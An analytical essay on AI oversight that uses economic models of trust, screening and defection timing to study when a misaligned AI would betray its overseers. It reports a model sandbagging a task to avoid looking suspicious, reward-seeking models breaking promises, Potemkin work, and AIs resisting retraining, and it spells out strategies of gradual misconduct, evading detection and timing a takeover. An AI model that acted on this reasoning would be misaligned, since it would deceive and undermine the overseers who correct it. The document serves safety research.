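When a betrayal could be catastrophic, even an overseer who is 99 per cent sure that the agent is trustworthy should start by giving it about a third of full authority. The formula assumes that the harm an agent can do is proportional to its authority. This would not hold for an AI system that needed only modest access to copy itself out of its developer's computers, so limiting its initial authority would give less protection.

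The overseer may also prefer that untrustworthy agents betray late. Hua and Watson find that if the overseer could commit to a schedule for granting authority, the best schedule would depend on how much the overseer loses from a betrayal compared with what the agent gains. If the overseer loses more than even the most tempted agent gains, the best schedule makes all untrustworthy agents betray in the first period. If the overseer loses less than the least tempted untrustworthy agent gains, the overseer prefers to have them all cooperate until authority is close to its maximum, because their good work in the meantime outweighs the eventual loss.

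Experiments suggest that people understand why it helps to start with small stakes. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice and let some of them choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. In theory, the stakes should be larger in the second round, but not too much larger, and Hua and Watson report that players did start small in order to cooperate. Hua and Watson also describe an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan in which subjects with good reason to doubt each other built trust when they could raise the stakes gradually.

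### Screening before an irreversible decision

Starting small works only if authority can be granted in small amounts. Some authority, such as academic tenure, is granted all at once and is hard to take back. *Reputation and screening in a noisy environment with irreversible actions* (Ekmekci and Maestri, 2020) models decisions of this kind, and is probably the closest formal analogue of handing control to an AI system. In each period, an overseer either keeps watching an agent through noisy signals or takes a final step, such as promotion, that ends the game. The agent wants to be promoted. The overseer wants to promote the commitment type but not the strategic type, which lowers its own payoff by behaving well while it waits.

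Ekmekci and Maestri prove that when both sides are very patient, nearly all the useful learning happens at the beginning of probation, so extending it reveals little more. A strategic agent in effect decides at the outset whether to imitate a trustworthy one, and if it does, it continues until promotion. If it expected giving up to be just as attractive later, its early effort would be wasted.

In a simple example, good work under supervision is worth 1 per period to the overseer, promoting a trustworthy agent is worth the equivalent of 2 per period, and promoting a strategic one is worth −8. The overseer is then indifferent between promotion and continued supervision at a reputation of 0.9, because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. If the initial reputation is 0.5, one in nine strategic agents imitates a trustworthy one, which brings the reputation of all well-behaved agents to exactly 0.9. The overseer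 eventually promotes all of them, so a tenth of the promotions go to strategic agents. If the initial reputation is 0.8, four in nine strategic agents imitate and are promoted.

The probation still has to be long, because otherwise every strategic agent would imitate. Suppose a strategic agent gets 1 per period from slacking under supervision, 0 from behaving well and 4 after promotion. Slacking is at least as good as imitation only if the periods after promotion carry at most a quarter of the agent's total discounted weight. At a discount factor of 0.99, that requires a probation of about 138 periods. The delay discourages imitation but adds little to what the overseer knows.

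Ekmekci and Maestri also find that screening fails when the overseer can choose between irreversible promotion and irreversible demotion. An agent that will be demoted once exposed has much less reason to reveal itself. Developers who would shut down or retrain any AI system they found untrustworthy are in a similar position.

### How much autonomy AI systems receive

The waiting rule matters for AI only if AI systems gain authority over time. The most detailed measurements come from the AI developer Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked users by default to approve each action. The table draws on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where a "turn" is a stretch of work from the agent's start to its stop.

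| Measure | Earlier, or with less experience | Later, or with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns (the top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
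| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

These users appear to have switched from approving actions in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. In the terms of the reputation models, they granted more authority without giving up monitoring. The typical turn stayed short, at about 45 seconds, and the longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with. Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Users may therefore be trusting the product rather than each model, so that a new model inherits access that its predecessors earned.

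Permissions have since widened further. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without approval. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts by default with an automated check that blocks risky actions.

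Some of this authority comes from inattention. In the same work, Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6 per cent of the time. They blocked about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 per cent. In a separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40 to 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them. An agent can thus gain effective authority from a run of uneventful requests, even if no one has decided to trust it more.

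### Capability and the decision to defer

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that this trend will continue. It argues that people keep current systems out of high-stakes work mostly because the systems are not yet good enough, and that more capable ones will run autonomously, on a huge scale and with wide access, because that will be very productive. This is one of several reasons its risk estimates rise with capability. For AI systems that triple the speed of AI research, it puts the risk without special precautions at the equivalent of a 0.25 per cent chance of AI takeover, rising to about 5 per cent for a tenfold speed-up and 25 per cent for full automation. These figures are one author's rough guesses.

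In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) describes how such a trend could lead to AI systems running factories, writing most code and monitoring one another before anything goes badly wrong. A misaligned system that tried a half-measure earlier would be making a mistake, since people would notice and respond. It might learn to behave well, or to avoid only the misconduct that people would detect.

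Developers will eventually have to decide which judgements to leave entirely to AI systems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes starting with partial deference, in which people trust AI systems on some tasks while keeping the ability to contain them on others. For full deference, which would include building successor systems and making strategic decisions, it recommends systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, roughly at the level of top human experts. Such systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee than more capable ones.

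Full deference resembles Ekmekci and Maestri's irreversible step, since people could no longer contain a system that turned out to be misaligned. The proposal tests alignment as well as capability, but mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming by other means and that the systems do not behave differently when tested. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the screening problem to those other means.

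### When authority does not depend on a clean record

Much of the evidence suggests that AI systems gain authority through good conduct, and lose it through misconduct, less reliably than this reasoning assumes. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey by the accounting firm EY of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41 per cent of whom said that their organisations let AI agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their agents. Yet EY also reports that 99 per cent of the organisations had at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that required intervention.

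Product design and the user's own skill also affect how much autonomy an agent gets. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates web-browsing agents near the top of its autonomy scale because their makers built them with few chances for users to step in. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five agent actions and an expert's about twelve. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), the autonomy developers granted varied far more from one developer to another than it did, on average, between kinds of work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how closely people monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as trust.

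An agent has less reason to keep a clean record if it rarely loses authority for misconduct. On the doubling path, suppose that overseers notice every betrayal but only sometimes remove the agent for it. When they don't, its authority grows as before. If they always remove it, the agent betrays once, in period 6. If they remove it for one betrayal in twenty, it behaves well for four periods and then betrays in every period until they remove it. If they remove it for one in 250, it betrays from the first period.

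Surveys suggest that the authority organisations give AI agents can shrink as well as grow. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on firms that use autonomous agents. The share that allowed agents to make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. Two monthly surveys are weak evidence of a trend.

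Competitive pressure makes developers more forgiving of minor misconduct, because withdrawing a productive system is expensive, and Redwood Research expects that avoiding deferring to AI systems will become increasingly uncompetitive. But the same pressure also leads an AI system to expect its access to grow quickly. This gives the system a reason to delay a sudden betrayal that people could not overlook and that it could attempt only once, unless it expects a successor to replace it first.

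## One large deviation or many small ones

Under the waiting rule, a betrayal ends the relationship, so the agent decides only when to betray. Many agents can also decide how much to take at a time. A dishonest bookkeeper can steal a little money every month or try to empty the accounts in a day, and an AI system that wanted computing power for its own purposes would have a similar choice. Which plan is better for the agent depends on the risks and on how much it values getting part of what it wants compared with getting all of it.

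### Three kinds of payoff

Suppose an agent could gain 100 units of something it wants. It can take one unit at a time, up to a hundred times, with a 2 per cent chance each time that overseers catch it and stop it for good. If they do, it doesn't get that unit but keeps the earlier ones. Alternatively, it can try once to take all 100 units, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and get nothing if it fails.

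If the agent's payoff is proportional to what it takes, only the average matters. The small takings bring in

0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + … + 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 42.5

units on average, and the single attempt brings in 30, so the agent does better with small takings.

Suppose the payoff has a threshold, so that anything short of the full 100 is worthless. This could describe an AI whose project people would dismantle as soon as they discovered it, unless the AI had already put itself beyond their reach. All hundred small takings must then succeed, which has a 13 per cent chance of happening, while the single attempt is more than twice as likely to work.

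A payoff can also level off once the agent has enough. An agent that wants only 10 units can take them one at a time and succeed 82 per cent of the time. A single large attempt has only a 30 per cent chance of success, and most of what it might win would be of no use. At these odds, an agent should take units one by one unless it needs 60 or more, in which case it should try for everything at once.

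Many payoffs rise more slowly as the number of units grows. If an agent's payoff is the square root of the number of units, 100 units are worth only ten times as much as one. Such an agent is risk-averse, meaning that it would accept a guaranteed amount smaller than a gamble's average value instead of taking the gamble. It would value the single attempt no more than a guaranteed 9 units, and the small takings the same as a guaranteed 35.

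| Payoff | Small takings | Single attempt | Chance of detection per taking at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full 100 counts | 13% chance | 30% chance | 1.2% |
| Proportional | 42.5 on average | 30 on average | 3.1% |
| Square root | As good as a certain 35 | As good as a certain 9 | 7.7% |
| 10 is enough | 82% chance | 30% chance | 11.3% |

The same monitoring can therefore lead agents with different goals to behave in opposite ways. If overseers catch 5 per cent of small takings, an agent whose payoff is proportional to the amount it takes expects only 19 units from them and switches to the single large attempt. An agent that wants only 10 units continues with small takings, which still get it the full amount 60 per cent of the time.

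The switch may be bad for the overseers. Raising the detection rate from 2 to 5 per cent cuts their average loss to the proportional agent from 42.5 units to 30, but they now face a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. If losing everything would be far more than a hundred times as bad as losing one unit, they were better off before. To make the agent prefer small takings again, they would have to reduce the single attempt's chance of success below 19 per cent.

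It also matters whether overseers can recover what the agent took. If they could take everything back on catching it, the agent's best plan for small takings would be to stop after about fifty, for an average gain of 18. The single attempt would then be better even with a proportional payoff. Overseers can probably recover diverted money or computing power, but not a secret that an AI has leaked. (The example also keeps the risk at 2 per cent throughout, although under noisy monitoring the evidence against a repeat offender builds up.)

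### When small gains prepare a large one

An agent can also combine the two plans. Suppose that only complete control has any value, and that each undetected small taking raises the large attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, starting from 30 per cent. If the current chance is P, one more small taking is worth the risk when

0.98 × (P + 0.01) > P,

which is true as long as P is below 0.49. The agent therefore makes 19 small takings and then tries for everything. It gets that far 68 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of gaining control is 0.68 × 0.49, or about 33 per cent. Observers who caught it early would see only petty misconduct, much like that of an agent with modest wants. This is the kind of preparation that Carlsmith calls early undermining.

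Overseers who improve their checks on small misconduct may bring forward an attempt at control, though one less likely to succeed. If they catch 1 per cent of small takings, the agent makes 69 of them in preparation for its attempt, and its overall chance of gaining control is 49 per cent. If they catch more than about 3.2 per cent, it makes the attempt immediately, with a 30 per cent chance of success.

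Good conduct might be a safer way for the agent to prepare for a sudden betrayal, because people would give it more authority. If this raised its chance of success as much as a small act of misconduct would, the agent would have no reason to risk the misconduct. Gradual exploitation that ends in a sudden betrayal is therefore most likely when misconduct builds the agent's capacity faster than trust does.

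### Is a small share of the world worth having?

People who study AI risk disagree about which payoff a misaligned AI would have. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2024) argues that an AI that took over 1 per cent of the world might get about 1 per cent of the future in expectation. An AI with a small share might well lose everything in a long conflict between different sets of values, but if one set eventually wins outright, there is some chance that it will be the AI's. Grace sees no obvious reason to put this chance below 1 per cent.

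An AI with unusual values could also spread them by ordinary means, such as arguing for them in public or, if it talked with billions of people every day, quietly taking them for granted. Grace guesses that for any AI at least as powerful as she is, but not powerful enough to take over the world, such methods are more promising than hiding its values and waiting. If so, people should expect less scheming, because an AI that promotes its values is easier to notice than one that hides them. They should also expect powerful attempts to change human values well before any AI could seize control, and Grace thinks that at worst people could lose everything they care about as a result. She presents all this as tentative.

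In the example, Grace's claim means that the payoff is roughly proportional. One reply is that removing all rivals brings a benefit that no partial share does, because nobody is left who could take the gains away. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives a simple model of this. An AI earns the same reward in every period that it runs, and in each period people have a fixed chance of shutting it down. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time loss and never faces that risk again.

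With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 periods' reward to the AI. Seizing control is worth 99 periods' reward, minus its cost. Saklakov assumes that a seizure always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, it would need at least a 51 per cent chance of success to be worth more than cooperation, even if the attempt had no cost.

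| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Value of complete control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 99 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 9% |

So complete control does bring a jump in value, but its size depends on how likely people are to shut the AI down. When shutdown is unlikely, the payoff is close to the one Grace describes. When shutdown is very likely, a partial share is worth little because the AI won't hold it for long, and even a poor chance of complete control becomes attractive. Saklakov treats the chance of shutdown as the same however the AI behaves, but real overseers would presumably be slower to shut down an AI that had given them no trouble.

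Another reply accepts the proportional payoff but disputes the risk. An AI that showed unwanted motives in tests or in use would alert its developers, who would retrain or replace it. Misaligned AIs would then tend to have either almost no power or enough to resist correction. In the example, this is equivalent to assuming a detection rate above 3.1 per cent, at which the proportional agent gives up small takings. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes the same process as a ratchet, drawing on a scenario by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers catch some of an AI's misconduct and train against it. Each round leaves them with an AI that is more patient or harder to catch, until they see no misconduct.

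The strength of this reply depends on whether developers can recognise the misconduct. They would probably notice an AI that campaigned openly for strange values, but they might miss a slight slant spread over millions of conversations. Training against the obvious cases could leave them with an AI that influences people in less noticeable ways. An AI could also pursue both influence and takeover. If it could win an audience without prompting its developers to retrain it, it could use that audience in a later bid for control.

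Small takings also require time. If each carries a 2 per cent risk, a proportional agent needs at least 47 opportunities before the small takings together are worth more than the single attempt. If AI systems went from modest to overwhelming abilities within a year or two, systems capable of only small gains might never have that many opportunities.

### Whether trade would be better still

Lawful trade offers small gains with hardly any risk of punishment. If the agent in the example could earn half a unit per period honestly, it would have 50 units after a hundred periods, which is more than it could expect from either kind of theft. On this view, capable AIs with unusual goals might simply become rich. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, also thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's institutions by surprise. That would lower the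 value of the single attempt and make trade better by comparison. But trade doesn't help an agent that needs all 100 units, and an AI that could seize control with little effort or risk would have less reason to trade for what it wants.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI too strong for people to punish or escape might take only part of what they produce. If it took everything, people would have little reason to go on producing. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything now, s what it can then take in each later period, and T what it gets in every period from a moderate tax. It prefers the tax when

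δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is its discount factor. If it could take 100 now and 5 per period afterwards, or 20 in every period, it would choose the tax at any discount factor above about 0.84.

Unlike the agent in the main example, Thompson's AI takes a little at a time only because people keep producing what it wants, not because it fears detection. The argument therefore holds only if the AI continues to benefit from keeping people at work. Thompson thinks it would, since even an AI that was better at everything might prefer to spend its own effort on tasks that people cannot do at all. This reasoning applies to goods that people make, but it gives much less reason to expect an AI to spare the land they live on, or anything else it could use more profitably without them.

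The two sides may fail to reach a bargain even if it would leave both better off than a conflict would. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely between people and AI systems of broadly human ability. People would have trouble judging how capable an AI was, so the two sides might disagree about who would win. Each side might also be unable to convince the other that it would keep its promises, particularly if the AI expected to be much stronger later.

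### Risk aversion and modest wants

Grace's example of an unusual value is a liking for red vertical stripes near the letter X. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay observes that much depends on whether a fair number of stripes would satisfy the AI or it would want people to spend all their time making them. An easily satisfied AI would have little use for the world's resources.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AIs to have payoffs that flatten as their resources grow, and then pay them for their work. Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If its payoff is proportional to its resources, developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate. Forethought, a research organisation, compares this with an AI whose payoff from wealth of w dollars is

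1 − e^(−0.01w).

This payoff can never exceed 1, and the first $69 provides half of that maximum. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise, an offer of $394 is enough to make it prefer cooperation to a 50 per cent chance of gaining the universe.

Developers can generally afford an offer that the AI would accept if it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling, unless the two chances are extremely close. They could not make such a deal with an AI that was almost certain of winning. Forethought also considers whether a paid AI might save its wages and gradually gain control, which would be a lawful version of the mixed case above. It argues that the wages would be small, and that a very risk-averse AI would avoid the investments it needed to multiply them.

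Risk aversion makes a large gamble less attractive, but it doesn't make an agent honest. Suppose the AI could steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The AI in Forethought's example would cooperate. An AI about seven times as risk-averse would steal the $10, because it would prefer the near-certainty to the chance of a larger sum. A highly risk-averse AI that can't rely on being paid for cooperating may therefore steal small amounts, so developers who want it to cooperate have to make honest payment both large enough and believable.

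Redwood Research suggests something similar for wants that are already easy to satisfy. An AI might care mainly about receiving high scores, for example, and developers could give it those scores as long as they didn't catch it behaving dangerously. If it would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of losing a guaranteed high score, it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was more than 0.99 times the chance that developers would keep their promise. If it were 90 per cent sure they would keep it, it would need to be about 89 per cent sure that a takeover would succeed.

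This works well only if the AI wants nothing more ambitious. An AI might care mostly about its scores and a little about long-term power. Once it was sure of the scores, its desire for power would influence its actions more, although it could still lose the scores if developers caught it.

To predict which pattern an AI would follow, then, developers need to know how its payoff changes at very large stakes, and they may learn little about this from its everyday choices. Another AI in Forethought's paper treats gambles of around $1,000 almost as if its payoff were proportional to the money, yet it would accept about $3.9 million instead of a 50% chance of getting the universe. Misjudging an AI in the other direction would be more dangerous, because one that is careful with small sums might still gamble on world control. Training has the same problem. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization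 of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), developers can afford to teach risk aversion only with low-stakes choices, but it has to carry over to choices with astronomically high stakes.

Asking the AI may not help much either. When Redwood Research offered the language model Claude Opus 4.6 real payments to find out what it wanted, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose. An AI with no preferences might answer this way, but so might one that had preferences and thought it unwise to admit them.

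## Time preference, replacement risk and when to defect

An agent that plans a single large betrayal also has to choose when to attempt it. Waiting may improve its chance of success, as people give it wider access or it gets better tools. But the agent may value a later success less, and while it waits, someone may retrain it, replace it or discover what it wants.

### The timing rule

Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt at time t would succeed. The discount rate r is the proportion by which the agent marks down a payoff for each month of delay, so a monthly discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 1 per cent. The hazard rate h is the chance per month that the agent loses its opportunity for good, given that it still has it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a plan to make the attempt at time t is worth

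p(t) × e^(−(r + h)t)

to the agent today. Waiting slightly longer raises this value as long as

p′(t) / p(t) > r + h,

where p′(t) is the speed at which the chance of success is rising. The agent therefore waits while its chance of success grows, in proportional terms, faster than the discount rate and the hazard rate combined. Separate hazards add up. A 2 per cent monthly risk of retraining, 2 per cent of replacement and 1 per cent of discovery make a hazard of about 5 per cent.

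Suppose the chance of success grows by 10 per cent a month. If r and h total 5 per cent, a month's delay multiplies the value of the attempt by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, so the agent waits. If they total 15 per cent, the factor is 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, so the agent acts now. The decision doesn't depend on the current chance of success. In the second case, even an agent with a 2 per cent chance will act immediately, although it will almost certainly fail, because it is too unlikely to survive until its odds are good.

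No chance of success can grow by 10 per cent a month indefinitely, since one that started at 2 per cent would pass 100 per cent after 41 months. It is more realistic to let the *odds* of success grow at a rate of 10 per cent a month. The proportional growth of p is then 0.1 × (1 − p), which slows as success becomes likely, and the agent acts when

p = 1 − (r + h) / 0.1,

or immediately if its chance is already higher than that. The table applies this to an agent that starts with a 2 per cent chance and doesn't discount the future.

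| Hazard per month | Chance of success when it acts | Months of waiting | Chance that it lasts long enough to act | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61 | 54% | 49% |
| 2% | 80% | 53 | 35% | 28% |
| 5% | 50% | 39 | 14% | 7% |
| 9% | 10% | 17 | 22% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 2% | 0 | 100% | 2.0% |

A higher hazard of replacement makes the agent much less likely to succeed, but the highest hazards in the range also guarantee that the agent makes an attempt. With a hazard of 5 per cent, six agents in seven never act, and overseers who replaced one of them would not know that it had been waiting.

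The hazard may also be concentrated on a known date. If developers announce that they will retire a model in three months, and nothing else threatens it before then, it should wait until just before the deadline and then make the attempt, whatever its odds.

### What the agent stands to lose

So far, failure has cost the agent nothing except its opportunity, and good behaviour has brought it no benefit. Let V be the value of success, C the cost of a failed attempt, and u what the agent gets each month from continued cooperation, all measured against being shut down with nothing. It then waits while

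u + p′ × (V + C) > (r + h) × [p × V − (1 − p) × C].

The left side is what the agent gains by waiting another month, which is the payoff from cooperating and a better chance of success. The right side is what it loses by delaying an attempt it could make today. In the next table, success is worth 100, its chance grows by 10 per cent a month, and r and h total 15 per cent. Under these conditions, the agent in the simpler case acted at once.

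| Monthly payoff from cooperating | Cost of failure | Chance of success at which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Any |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 | 20 | 67% |

Having a fairly small amount to lose can deter a misaligned AI from a desperate early attempt to defect. At a 2 per cent chance of success, failure is 49 times as likely as success, so even a modest loss from failure outweighs the prize in expectation.

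It is less clear that an AI would lose much from a failed betrayal. A system that expects developers to retrain it next month loses little if they catch it and retrain it today. It would lose more if it expected some future benefit, such as payment for honest work, or if its attempt would lead people to search its successors for the same goals.

### Retraining, replacement and successors

If developers replaced a model every six months on average, the hazard from replacement alone would be about 17 per cent a month. The chance of successful defection would have to double about every four months to make waiting worthwhile. Developers can also drop a model for reasons unrelated to its conduct, for example because a rival has released a better one or new managers have changed the company's plans.

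A model whose abilities stay fixed can improve its chances mainly by gaining access as people come to trust it. Most of the growth in ability goes to later models. Much therefore depends on whether the agent expects its successors to want what it wants. Suppose a success by a successor would be worth a share s of a success by the agent itself, judged by the agent's own goals, and that the successor would have the same chance at any given date. Replacement then destroys only the remaining share, so the hazard that matters is

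h × (1 − s).

With a hazard of 15 per cent and a share of 80 per cent, this is only 3 per cent, so an agent whose chances grow by 10 per cent a month should wait. If its successors will share its goals completely, the agent does not need to survive. It can leave the attempt to whichever successor is best placed to succeed, and it has good reason not to spoil their chances with a clumsy attempt.

However, small changes in goals can add up. If each new version preserves 95 per cent of the value left by the one before, about 36 per cent remains after twenty versions. An agent might accept any one of these changes and still object to the whole series. It can't rely on later versions to stop the process, because their goals will have changed too.

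A scheming AI that already behaves however its training rewards gets the same score whatever its ultimate goals are. One view is that retraining would therefore change those goals very little. But equal scores also mean that training does nothing to preserve them, so they could drift as a side effect of other changes. The AI might try to prevent this by steering its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking and which may be extremely difficult. If an AI could do this before it was capable of a takeover, retraining would give it no reason to hurry. Otherwise, the first AI to attempt a takeover may be one that expects to lose its goals and acts while it is still badly prepared.

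That AI might be weaker than people tend to imagine, perhaps below human level at many tasks and far above it at others. It would also have to understand its situation well enough to see that delay was dangerous. An AI can have good general judgement and still reason badly about its future selves, because nothing in its training has tested that skill. Some systems might therefore act earlier or later than the rule prescribes. Others may not mind having their goals changed, so retraining would not threaten them, but they also seem less likely to be the single-minded kind that would want to take over.

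### Agents that care only about the current task

An agent that cares only about its current task gains nothing from a better chance to misbehave after the task ends. If misconduct would help with the task, the agent has to misbehave before then.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* analyses systems of roughly this kind. A "fitness-seeker" is an AI motivated to do well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high score on the current task. Redwood Research thinks the misconduct of current AIs, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program or playing down problems in their work, increasingly looks like fitness-seeking. Redwood Research's earlier essay *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that such motives are far from certain to arise, particularly if developers use training techniques that make it easier for well-intentioned models to score highly.

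Redwood Research expects people to notice most fitness-seekers early, because these AIs can't wait patiently for people to put them in charge, and many don't care about being caught after the task is over. One might try something blatant to rescue a failing task. Another might report misconduct by another copy of itself, since it gains nothing from that copy's reward. Some might even admit to being misaligned if a test rewarded the admission.

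Fitness-seekers' misconduct may never be incriminating enough to make developers stop and work out how to avoid it. Redwood Research therefore expects much of the danger from fitness-seekers to arise when developers already have some idea that their systems are probably misaligned. Developers may not correct the problem even if an impatient AI gives itself away, as a hopeful reading of the timing rule would predict. They might treat each incident as a fault in one product, or train against it and carry on.

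A short horizon does not make an agent careless about checks that could affect its current score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

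When people cannot easily check its work, a fitness-seeker may produce something that looks good but is of little use. Redwood Research calls this "Potemkin work" and considers it a serious danger in AI safety research, where good work is hard to tell from bad. Research that makes AIs more capable would suffer less, since developers can run experiments to see whether performance improves. Potemkin work would resemble the gradual exploitation of noisy monitoring, except that the AI would not plan beyond the next score.

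One member of the family, the "deployment influence-seeker", behaves more like a patient schemer. It wants to be the system that does the work throughout deployment. It has reason to hide its own misconduct and even that of other copies, since exposure could lead developers to withdraw or retrain the model. In the timing rule, discovery adds to its hazard, whereas a system that cares only about the current score can ignore any discovery that comes after the task.

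Motives can also change after developers release a model. Redwood Research worries that one copy might develop an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the goal on to other copies through shared records or memory. It cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" as a milder example of such spreading. An AI whose goals changed in this way would have a reason to wait, so its earlier impatience would not reliably predict its later conduct.

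Even an AI that stayed short-sighted might eventually seize control, once that became the surest way to get its reward. It would try during the first task in which a takeover was both possible and worthwhile to it, without having held back strategically before then. By that point it might have cheated visibly in petty ways for years without seeming to threaten anyone.

### Which goals training favours

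In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually a computer program, scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts implying that the grader preferred one style of code and some other authority preferred the opposite, and trained a second copy on the reverse. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so the difference between the copies showed whose preference the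 model followed. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler but less reliable, because GPT-5.5 treated such a conflict in a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the other three, while choices between those three changed comparatively little. The trend was pronounced on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

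Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
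|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

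They also tried the method on models whose behaviour they knew. After Redwood Research trained an open OpenAI model to cheat on tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Similar training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5.

The finding may not hold for every model. In December, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same approach showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. A null result on one other model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

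The study leaves open whether a reward-seeking model wants high scores for their own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Its definition of reward-seeking covers both kinds of model, and both would follow the grader in these experiments. This is the more important question for the timing of a betrayal, because a model that wants high scores for their own sake would have little reason to wait, while one protecting another goal might wait for years.

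Other researchers study why such traits spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want measurements that researchers can use to compare and test the verbal arguments that now dominate this debate.

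*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the problem with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, where training copies answers in proportion to their reward and changes nothing else about them,

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and those answers succeed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the rest. The covariance between the habit and reward is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so one round of training makes the habit about 4.5 percentage points more common. If the habit started in 1 per cent of answers and kept the same advantage each round, it would appear in more than half of them after 26 rounds.

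A trait can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking* describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where reward depended on the quality of the answer, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. A long-term goal might spread in the same way if it made a model try harder in training, although the simulation does not show that such goals do.

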